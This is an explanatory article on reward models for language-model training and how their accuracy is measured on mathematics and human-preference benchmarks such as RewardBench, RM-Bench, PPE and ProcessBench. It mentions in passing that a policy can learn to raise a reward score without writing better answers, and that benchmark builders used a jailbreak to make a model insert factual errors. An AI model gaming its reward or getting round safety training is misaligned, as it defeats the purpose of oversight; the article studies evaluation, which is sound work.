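# Reward-model accuracy on mathematical reasoning and on natural-language preferences

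## What a reward model is and what its accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and one or more answers, and scores or ranks the answers. Developers use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to choose among answers the policy has already written. The accuracy of a reward model is the share of test comparisons in which it ranks the better answer first. The better answer is usually the correct one in mathematics, which someone can check, and the one people liked more in open conversation. A change to a reward model can raise its accuracy on mathematics without changing its accuracy on conversation, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the test counted as better.

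### How developers use the scores

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described a method that much later work followed. Hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A reward model with six billion parameters learned from these pairs to output one number per answer. The language model being trained, called the policy, then wrote new answers to customers' prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more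 likely. The researchers also penalized the policy for drifting far from its starting version, because the score is only a proxy for human judgment and a policy can learn to raise it without writing better answers.

The other main use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) applied this method to school mathematics. The policy wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a reward model, which the paper calls a verifier, picked the one to return. Both uses depend on the reward model scoring better answers above worse ones, so researchers usually measure its quality by its accuracy at comparing answers.

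### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models that learn from pairs rest on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training method from it. Each item in a comparison has a hidden positive strength, and its probability of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ becomes

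$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reward model gives two answers the scores 2.0 and 1.0. Their strengths are $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, so the first answer wins with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

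Training needs a number that falls as the predictions improve. For a pair in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the labeller chose the answer with the score 2.0, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. Training changes the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over the data set. A pair scored in the wrong order has a stronger effect on the weights than a pair scored in the right order. With a gap of one point, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.73 for the wrong order and 0.27 for the right order. Some papers write the same loss as $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)})$.

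The labels determine what a reward model's scores measure, and the loss does not require those labels to be human preferences. If a developer uses a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, the same loss will train a model to rank by correctness. Lambert points out that such a model is still a Bradley-Terry model, although parts of the literature have given it other names.

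### Types of reward model

A scalar reward model outputs one number and no explanation. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal representation of an answer's last token into a score. Because the reward model scores each answer separately, it can rank 100 answers with 100 scores, while a judge that only compares two answers at a time would need 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair.

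A generative reward model writes its verdict or score as text. Given two answers, it typically composes a critique and then names a winner. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) expresses this as a product of two probabilities, with $c$ for the critique and $l$ for the verdict on answers $y_A$ and $y_B$:

$$P(c, l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B) \cdot P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, c).$$

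One way to train such a model is to score only its verdict, in the hope that sound critiques will follow. A poor critique then gets full credit if it happens to end in the right verdict. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to compare the answers without special training, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge.

A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model trained to reason at length before it gives its verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference data, describes a failed first attempt to build a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that answers directly. The paper concludes that the method needs a starting model that reasons before it responds, and switches to one.

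A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Commonly, it learns from labels that mark every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and it outputs a prediction at the end of each step. Comparing whole solutions then requires combining the step scores, for instance by taking their average or minimum. An outcome reward model learns from one label for the entire solution. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training such verifiers, describes them as estimating the probability that a candidate solution is correct.

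Mathematical training can often do without any of these. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The policy writes its working and puts the final answer in a marked box. A short program then compares the boxed answer with the stored answer, 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, classes such rules as "model-free" rewards and cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a system trained this way.

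Reward models are still used for mathematics because the rule-based checker has two limits. It requires a known answer, which is available for a training set but not when a user brings a new problem and the system must choose among a hundred sampled solutions. It also checks only the final answer, so it accepts a faulty derivation that reaches the correct answer. An outcome reward model trained on labels from such a checker has this second weakness too, and process reward models exist largely to address it.

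### Correctness labels and preference labels

Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires deciding which answer in each comparison is better. A correctness label marks the answer that is right, as established by a known answer, a program or a checked solution. For example, one solution to the equation 3x + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from both sides, gets 3x = 15 and concludes that x = 5. Another mistakenly adds 5 to the right-hand side, gets 3x = 25 and concludes that x = 25/3. Putting 5 back into the equation gives 20, so the first solution is correct and a labeller who disagreed would be wrong.

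A preference label marks the answer that a person or group preferred. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells the user to run through the slides, sleep and stop worrying. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one rehearsal and a couple of points to get across, and tells the user to rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, and a checker could find no mistake in either reply. Many people would choose the warmer reply and some the shorter one, and both groups would be labelling honestly.

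A prompt's subject does not determine whether its replies are labelled for correctness or for preference. Suppose a shopper asks what the total reduction is when a shop takes 30% off a price and then another 20% off at the till. The first reply adds the two discounts in friendly, well-spaced steps and arrives at 50%. The second is a single line: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the reduction is 44%. The second reply is right, but a shopper who does not check the arithmetic may well prefer the first because it is easier to follow. The correctness label would then favour the second reply and the preference label the first, so a reward model that ranked the second reply higher would be marked right on a correctness test and wrong on a preference test.

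Conversational prompts can also have correctness labels. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, includes conversational prompts whose labels depend on facts. On a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the correct reply explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong reply replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". It is therefore more useful to divide tests by label than by topic. A correctness test is a benchmark, or part of one, with correctness labels, and a preference test is one with preference labels.

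Correctness labels and preference labels agree on many pairs, since people generally dislike wrong answers when they notice them. The contractors who ranked answers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had instructions to consider truthfulness. How closely preference labels match correctness depends on whether people can spot errors and how much they care about them compared with clarity, tone or length.

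### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of two-answer comparisons in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. For a test set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, Liu and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big],$$

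where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random scores get 50%. For a generative reward model that names a winner directly, one counts the verdicts that match the label.

Accuracy records only whether the reward model scores the better reply higher, and ignores the size of the gap. One reward model in Liu and colleagues' study gave the correct reply about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48 and a version made wrong by changing one word 4.47. This counts as a full success, although under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.01 means the probability that the correct reply is preferred is barely above one half. The same model failed when the correct reply was paired with a longer version of the wrong one, which scored 4.66. Because the training loss depends on the size of the gap, it can fall for some time with no change in accuracy.

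How good a given accuracy is also depends on the labels. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors outside the training data with 69.6%. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An accuracy of 72% on human preferences can therefore mean that the model agrees with people about as often as they agree among themselves, while on a set of equations it would mean that the model had misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs.

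Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores a correct or preferred answer highest among N candidates. If only one candidate is correct or preferred, random scoring has a 1/N chance of picking it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), another test set, pairs one correct answer with three incorrect ones for most prompts, so random scoring gets 25% on those. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower random baseline leaves more room to see improvement.

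The test format affects how large an improvement looks. Suppose the correct answer outscores each of its three rivals with the same probability, independently of the other two. A reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy then ranks the correct answer first on 0.8³, or 51%, of prompts, and one with 90% pairwise accuracy does so on 0.9³, or 73%. The same improvement is therefore a gain of 10 points on pairs and 22 points on sets of four.

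The three comparisons are not independent, even when scores are random. Independence would put chance accuracy at 0.5³, or 12.5%, but it is actually 25%. All three comparisons use the correct answer's score, so if that score is high enough to beat the first rival, it will probably beat the second as well. With real reward models, the comparisons are further correlated because some prompts make all three hard and others make all three easy.

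For example, a test might have ten prompts, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. One reward model gets all three comparisons wrong on two of the prompts and every other comparison right. Its pairwise accuracy is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and its best-of-4 accuracy is also 80%. Another reward model gets one comparison wrong on each of three prompts and the rest right. Its pairwise accuracy is 27 out of 30, or 90%, but its best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. The two formats rank these models in opposite orders, so converting one kind of accuracy into the other requires knowing how the errors are distributed across prompts. If a reward model improves much more on a best-of-4 mathematics test than on a pairwise preference test, part of the difference may come from the formats alone.

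## Tests of mathematical correctness

A correctness test in mathematics needs problems with known answers, right and wrong solutions to each problem, and a rule for counting successes. The seven tests described here differ in all three. Four use problems from MATH, a public collection of competition problems with worked solutions, or from MATH500, a subset of 500 of those problems. Typical scores on these four still range from about 30% to above 95%.

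### RewardBench and RewardMATH

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test set for reward models. Its mathematics part has 447 pairs, each containing a correct reference solution written by a person and an incorrect solution written by a language model. The incorrect solutions come from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled the individual steps. The metric is pairwise accuracy, so chance is 50%.

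The published results combine these mathematics pairs with 984 pairs of correct and buggy programs in one "Reasoning" score, which weights mathematics and code equally. The top model in the paper's own ranking, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 97.3%. Even if it made no mistakes on code, it must have ranked at least 94.6% of the mathematics pairs correctly.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, found two faults in these pairs. The right and wrong solutions look different from each other, and one comparison per problem is weak evidence. Their test, RewardMATH, compares one right solution with nine wrong ones. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the right solution above all nine, which random scoring would do 10% of the time. Because this standard is strict, the researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, the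 average over problems of a score that is 1 if the right solution ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if last. Random scoring would average about 0.29.

Reward models score much higher on the RewardBench pairs than on RewardMATH, although both tests use MATH500 problems. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models and reward models for mathematics, describes accuracy on the RewardBench pairs as saturated at above 95%, while most reward models reached about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

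Part of the gap arises because RewardMATH compares each correct solution with nine incorrect ones. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct solution above any single incorrect one 85% of the time. If the nine comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct solution first on 0.85⁹, or 23%, of problems. A model with 85% pairwise accuracy can therefore score below 30% on RewardMATH even if the solutions are no harder to tell apart.

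The same argument fails for a reward model with 95% pairwise accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would score 0.95⁹, or 63%. In the worst case, no two errors fall on the same problem, so a 5% error rate across nine comparisons would make it fail 45% of the problems and score 55%. To score 30%, a reward model must fail 70% of the problems, which takes an error rate of at least 70/9, or 7.8%, on individual comparisons. Any model that fell from above 95% to 30% must therefore have been less accurate on RewardMATH's individual comparisons.

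The other cause is the style of the solutions. *AceMath* notes that human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. In RewardBench, the correct solution is always the human-written one, so a reward model could score well by learning to recognize terse, textbook-like prose without following the algebra. Kim and colleagues therefore used correct solutions rewritten by GPT-4, so that both solutions in each comparison are machine-written.

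The change in rankings supports this second explanation. More competing answers would lower every model's score but would tend to leave the order roughly intact. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top-ranked models on RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had come last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-reward came first on RewardMATH.

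Some of the lowest RewardMATH scores came from general language models that were asked to give each solution a mark. Most of these models scored close to zero, well below chance, because they gave every solution the same mark and a tie counts as a failure. These scores show that the models did not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, not that they preferred wrong ones.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, offer another reason for the high RewardBench scores: developers often train reward models on PRM800K, so some models have probably seen the test material. The paper puts the best accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs at 97% and describes both sets as saturated. None of these studies measures how much contamination, style and the number of competing answers each contribute to the gap.

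### Right and wrong solutions from the same model

RewardMATH makes the right and wrong solutions look more alike, but the right one still comes from GPT-4 and the nine wrong ones from a mixture of models. A reward model that gives higher scores to GPT-4's writing style would have an advantage. One way to avoid this is to take the right and wrong solutions from the same model.

RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, includes 529 items that test mathematical correctness. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each MATH problem, using random sampling so that they differed. The researchers checked the final answers against the known ones and picked one right and one wrong solution per problem. They dropped problems for which GPT-4o had produced only right or only wrong solutions.

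Each solution comes in three deliberately different styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o's original solution served as the formatted version. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make the plain version and summarized that to make the concise one. In mathematics, concise solutions average 319 tokens (word fragments) when right and 321 when wrong, and formatted solutions average 720 in both cases. Length alone is therefore almost no help in telling right solutions from wrong ones when the styles match.

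Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per problem, which Liu and colleagues arrange in a three-by-three matrix:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the three diagonal cells, where both solutions have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the right solution is longer or more formatted, and hard accuracy is the average over the three where the wrong solution is. Chance accuracy is 50% in every cell, and the overall score is the average of all nine cells.

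A reward model that always picked the longer, more formatted solution would get 100% on the easy cells, 0% on the hard cells and about 50% on the diagonal, for an average of 50%. A model that ignored style would do equally well in all nine cells. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures style bias.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall on RM-Bench in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones across the benchmark's four domains. On mathematics its hard accuracy was 28.4%, so it usually preferred a wrong solution with better presentation to a right one. Its average on mathematics was still 60.6% because it did better on the easy and normal comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct leaned the other way, towards plainer answers, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones across all domains.

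*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tests reward models under conditions closer to those in which developers use them. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has one part with preference labels and another, PPE Correctness, with correctness labels. MATH is one of the five problem sets in PPE Correctness. The researchers drew 500 MATH problems at random and had a language model answer each one 32 times, then repeated this with three other models. They marked every answer automatically.

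They dropped any problem that a model had answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. If a problem's 32 answers are all right or all wrong, it doesn't matter which one a reward model chooses. If only one or two are right, they may be lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. They kept up to 128 of the remaining problems per model, up to 512 in all, each with 32 answers by the same model.

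PPE scores these sets in three ways:

- A best-of-K curve shows how often the reward model's top choice is right as the number of candidates, K, grows from 1 to 32.
- The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure for classifiers, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The researchers first rescale the scores within each problem. Chance is 50%.
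- Pairwise accuracy uses five pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong answer. Chance is again 50%.

Several of the 32 answers may be right, so a random pick can succeed more often than once in 32 tries. If 12 are right, it succeeds 37.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would always succeed, since the filter guarantees at least one right answer. The best-of-K curve can fall as K grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores very highly. Frick and colleagues therefore report both the curve's highest point and its value at K = 32.

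On the MATH pairs, the best trained reward model in the paper, Athene-RM-70B, had an accuracy of 79%. Claude 3.5, a general model from Anthropic used as a judge, scored 86% with one prompt and only 63% with another, so the wording of a judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. The researchers also included a control, NaiveVerbosityModel, which picks the longer response. It scored 50% on MATH, as it should if length gives no advantage. On the programming problems it scored 31%, so the longer program was usually the wrong one.

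### Problems from outside MATH

Developers have trained models on MATH for years, so a reward model may already have seen a problem or its solution. Tan and colleagues took the math problems in their test, JudgeBench, from LiveBench, a benchmark that adds new questions every month to reduce the chance that models have trained on them. These problems come from competitions such as the AMC 12 and the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

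GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Because an automatic checker sometimes rejected right answers for their formatting, GPT-4o-mini also marked the answers, and the researchers discarded any answer on which it and the checker disagreed. This left 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 56 of them in mathematics.

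JudgeBench uses different scoring rules for scalar reward models and for judges, so the same percentage means different things for each. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so its chance level is 50%. A judge reads both answers together and may favour whichever comes first, so Tan and colleagues run it twice, with the order swapped. If it picks a different answer the second time, the pair counts as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would choose the right answer twice in only 25% of cases, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Claude 3 Haiku's 34% on mathematics is therefore better than random guessing, although it would be below chance for a scalar reward model.

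There are only 56 mathematics pairs, so each one is worth 1.8 percentage points. The best mathematics score in the paper is 87.5% (49 pairs), from OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. The best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 83.9% (47 pairs). A difference of two pairs does not establish which model is better at mathematics.

Using one model to write all the answers also has a drawback, because the pairs are hardest for that model to judge. Tan and colleagues built a second set from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy over all subjects was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. A low score for a judge closely related to GPT-4o may therefore be partly due to GPT-4o having written the answers.

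Tan and colleagues also asked the judges to solve the problems. Across all subjects, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy as a solver, but in mathematics all four models tested did better as judges. GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% and judged 64% correctly. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a similar link on RewardMATH. Across eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the correlation between a model's score at solving MATH problems and its RewardMATH score was 0.83. The sample is small, and models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at most other things, so the correlation does not isolate mathematical skill. It is still consistent with the idea that performance on these tests depends heavily on whether the scorer could have solved the problem.

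RewardBench 2 also avoids familiar problems, but instead of competition questions it uses unpublished prompts that people had sent to chatbots, with their consent. Malik and colleagues checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common benchmarks. The 183 items in the mathematics part range from secondary-school geometry to university calculus and combinatorics, and include some physics and chemistry. The candidate answers come from a pool of 20 models, so the correct answers don't all share one style.

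User questions come without an answer key, so the researchers provisionally treated the answer that most models agreed on as right. They then assembled sets of one right and three wrong answers and checked every item by hand, because programs that extract a final answer from free text often make mistakes.

### The first wrong step

Most of these tests label a solution by its final answer, so, like a rule-based checker, they miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in 3,400 solutions by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these solutions, 400 are to problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain mostly olympiad-level problems. Each solution is divided into numbered steps, and the task is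 to identify the first wrong step or say that there is none.

One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets cos 28° instead of cos 152°. The identity is false because the two sides have opposite signs. The label marks the step with the false identity. Later steps have no labels, because a valid deduction from a false premise is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

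Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics labeled the solutions, using reference solutions as a guide. Three people read each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, possibly including some of the hardest cases. The first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, so some labels are probably wrong.

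In each problem set, half of the solutions given to the annotators had the right final answer. The annotators found errors in 3.5% of those solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems, a right answer was therefore not reliable evidence of sound reasoning.

This also affects RM-Bench and PPE, which label MATH solutions by their final answers, so some of their "right" solutions must contain bad steps. The 18.8% does not carry over directly, because different models wrote those solutions, but a reward model that correctly penalized a bad step in one could still lose a point. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* raises a related problem with RewardBench, citing findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong, though that rate is for the whole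 collection, not the 447 pairs.

ProcessBench needs a different metric from the others. Let $a$ be the accuracy on faulty solutions, where the model must name the exact step, and $b$ the accuracy on sound ones. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that always declared a solution sound would have 100% accuracy on sound solutions ($b$) and 0% on faulty ones ($a$), so its score would be 0. A model with 50% accuracy on faulty solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 64%, below the ordinary average of the two, 70%. Chance accuracy depends on the length of the solution. An eight-step solution has nine possible verdicts, so blind guessing would be right 11% of the time.

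Most process reward models did badly in 2024, although they score each step and so should have an advantage here. Math-Shepherd, an early open one, averaged 31.5% and fell from 47.9% on GSM8K to 23.8% on Omni-MATH. Its developers estimated how often a language model reached the right final answer when continuing from a given step, and used these estimates instead of human labels to judge whether the step was sound. Since models often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems, this method can label bad steps as good. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model given only a prompt, averaged 87.9%.

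Step labels still made a difference in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which compared several process reward models on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale training on labelled steps, was the strongest overall. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

### "Chat" subsets with correctness labels

Several benchmarks have sections that look like tests of conversation but have correctness labels, including the chat section of RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues started with AlpacaEval, a set of everyday chatbot prompts, and removed 286 that did not involve facts about the world, leaving 519. GPT-4o wrote a good answer to each. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, to make it insert factual errors into the answer. Human annotators checked that the first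 version was accurate and that the second contained the error, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed. The paper gives the number of remaining items as 183 in its text and 129 in its table of statistics.

A reward model does well on the chat part of RM-Bench if it detects false statements. The annotators never said which answer they preferred, and the researchers removed the prompts most likely to divide people by taste. An improvement on this part is therefore evidence about factual accuracy in conversation, but little evidence about agreement with human preferences.

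The Factuality part of RewardBench 2, with 475 items, works in a similar way. Some of the wrong answers are a model's natural mistakes, and others come from a model told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer separately, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only if both agreed. They only spot-checked the results, so these labels are less reliable than the hand-checked ones in mathematics, and a misconception shared by both models could remain in them.

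The Focus part of RewardBench 2 has 495 items and tests whether an answer addresses the question. To make the wrong answers, the researchers had a language model slightly rewrite the user's prompt, then used answers to the altered prompt as answers to the original. For example, a request for a poem about autumn might get a good poem about winter. This method determines which answer is right, regardless of which poem a reader prefers. The researchers checked the method by hand but did not check every item.

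Focus takes this technique from LLMBar, an older set of pairs labelled by whether an answer follows the instructions. LLMBar also supplies 419 of the 456 pairs in the "Chat Hard" part of the original RewardBench. Like Focus, Chat Hard mainly tests whether a reward model can detect an answer to the wrong question.

### How much room the tests have left

Most published scores on these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the models tested are no longer the strongest. The best score on a fixed test can only rise, so the figures below are lower bounds on what current models can do.

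| Test | Mathematics items | Chance | High score reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 447 pairs | 50% | above 95% (2024) | *AceMath* |
| RewardMATH | MATH500 problems, 10 solutions each | 10% | about 30% or less for most models (2024) | *AceMath* |
| RM-Bench | 529 problems, 9 comparisons each | 50% | 71.4%, InternLM2-7B-reward (2024) | Liu and colleagues |
| PPE, MATH pairs | up to 512 problems, 5 pairs each | 50% | 86%, Claude 3.5 (2024) | Frick and colleagues |
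| RewardBench 2 | 183 sets of four | 25% | 89.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Malik and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | 56 pairs | 50%, or 25% for a judge run twice | 87.5%, o3-mini (2025) | Tan and colleagues |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | about 11% for eight steps | 87.9%, o1-mini (2024) | Zheng and colleagues |

RewardBench was saturated by 2024. RewardBench 2 still left room for improvement when it appeared, but how much depended on the type of reward model. According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 70% on mathematics, but its results table lists twelve at 70% or more. The best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.6%, which left more than 20 points to gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general reasoning model from Google used as a judge, scored 89.8%, which left about 10 points, or 19 of the 183 items. Stronger reasoning models released since 2025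 may well have closed much of that smaller gap. A new model that scores only slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did would have little room to show a real improvement in mathematics.

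## Tests of human preference

A reward model's score on a preference test depends partly on how far the people behind the labels agree with one another.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

PPE Human Preference, one half of PPE, takes its labels from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for one or for a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 popular, high-scoring models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 comparisons at random from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three each. The prompts are in over 121 languages, including 8,842 in English, and 2,564 prompts involve mathematics.

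Each pair has one vote, from the person who entered the prompt. The vote shows which answer that person chose, but not why, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they checked the facts. It also doesn't show what other people would have chosen. The accuracy figures exclude ties, so random guessing would score 50%.

A group of language models acting together as a judge had the best score in 2024, 68.6%. The table compares it with other scores from the same paper. The last column covers only pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer.

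| Scorer | All prompts | Mathematics prompts | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of language-model judges | 68.6% | 73.6% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B, the best trained reward model | 66.6% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61.6% | 62.7% |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 57.5% | 6.1% |

Always choosing the longer answer predicted 59.8% of votes, which was better than five of the trained reward models. The same rule scored 50% on the MATH pairs in PPE Correctness, so length helps predict people's choices but not which solution is right. GPT-4o did little better than chance on pairs where the shorter answer won. Some drop is expected, because even an ideal predictor does worse on votes that go against the general tendency. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the most accurate on these pairs but one of the least accurate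 overall.

The language-model judges in the table predicted votes on mathematics prompts about five points more accurately than votes in general. Trained reward models showed no such pattern. Athene-RM-70B was two points more accurate on mathematics, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.4% to 60.7%.

*DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, reports a larger difference on other Arena votes, again without ties. One reward model predicted 87.5% of votes on 120 mathematics pairs and 74.2% on 376 general pairs. Another predicted 70.8% of the mathematics votes and 59.6% of the general ones. The samples are small, but gaps of 13 and 11 points are unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that voters often notice when a mathematical answer is wrong, so a reward model that can do the mathematics can predict their choice.

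A scorer can mispredict many individual votes and still rank the 20 models almost as the voters do. The ranking from the group of judges had a correlation of 0.965 with the voters' ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy in the paper, 56.6%, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.955. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 pairs, so quirks of individual voters and random errors by the scorer largely cancel out in the ranking, but they still lower accuracy because it counts every vote separately.

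### How far divided voters explain the scores

A score of 68% could mean that the judges were weak or that the votes were hard to predict. Frick and colleagues chose models already trained with RLHF, expecting their answers to be harder for a reward model to tell apart. When two answers are about equally good, the vote depends more on the voter's taste, which a reward model has no information about.

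Measuring how often people agree requires several people to judge the same pair, but PPE has only one vote per pair. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors may not apply to the Arena. The contractors followed shared instructions, while Arena visitors vote by their own standards, which probably lowers agreement. Leaving out ties probably raises agreement by removing some of the closest pairs.

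Even a reliable rate of agreement between people would not directly give the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Suppose 84% of people prefer the more popular answer in every pair. Two people chosen at random would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs, but a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match 84% of individual votes.

If people were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people would again agree on 73% of pairs, but the same reward model would match only 73% of votes. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%.

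Later scores suggest that accuracy on PPE Human Preference can exceed 68%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025) reports 77.3% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 79.8% for an experimental version trained on more data. Newer models may have done better. If these scores are sound, the judges of 2024 failed to predict many votes that could have been predicted from the text. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

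The Skywork scores warrant caution because they are the developers' own and because the training data came from more than 40 public collections of preference pairs. Frick and colleagues had already released their test publicly and warned that leakage into training data was a real possibility. If some of the test's votes were in those collections, the scores would be too high.

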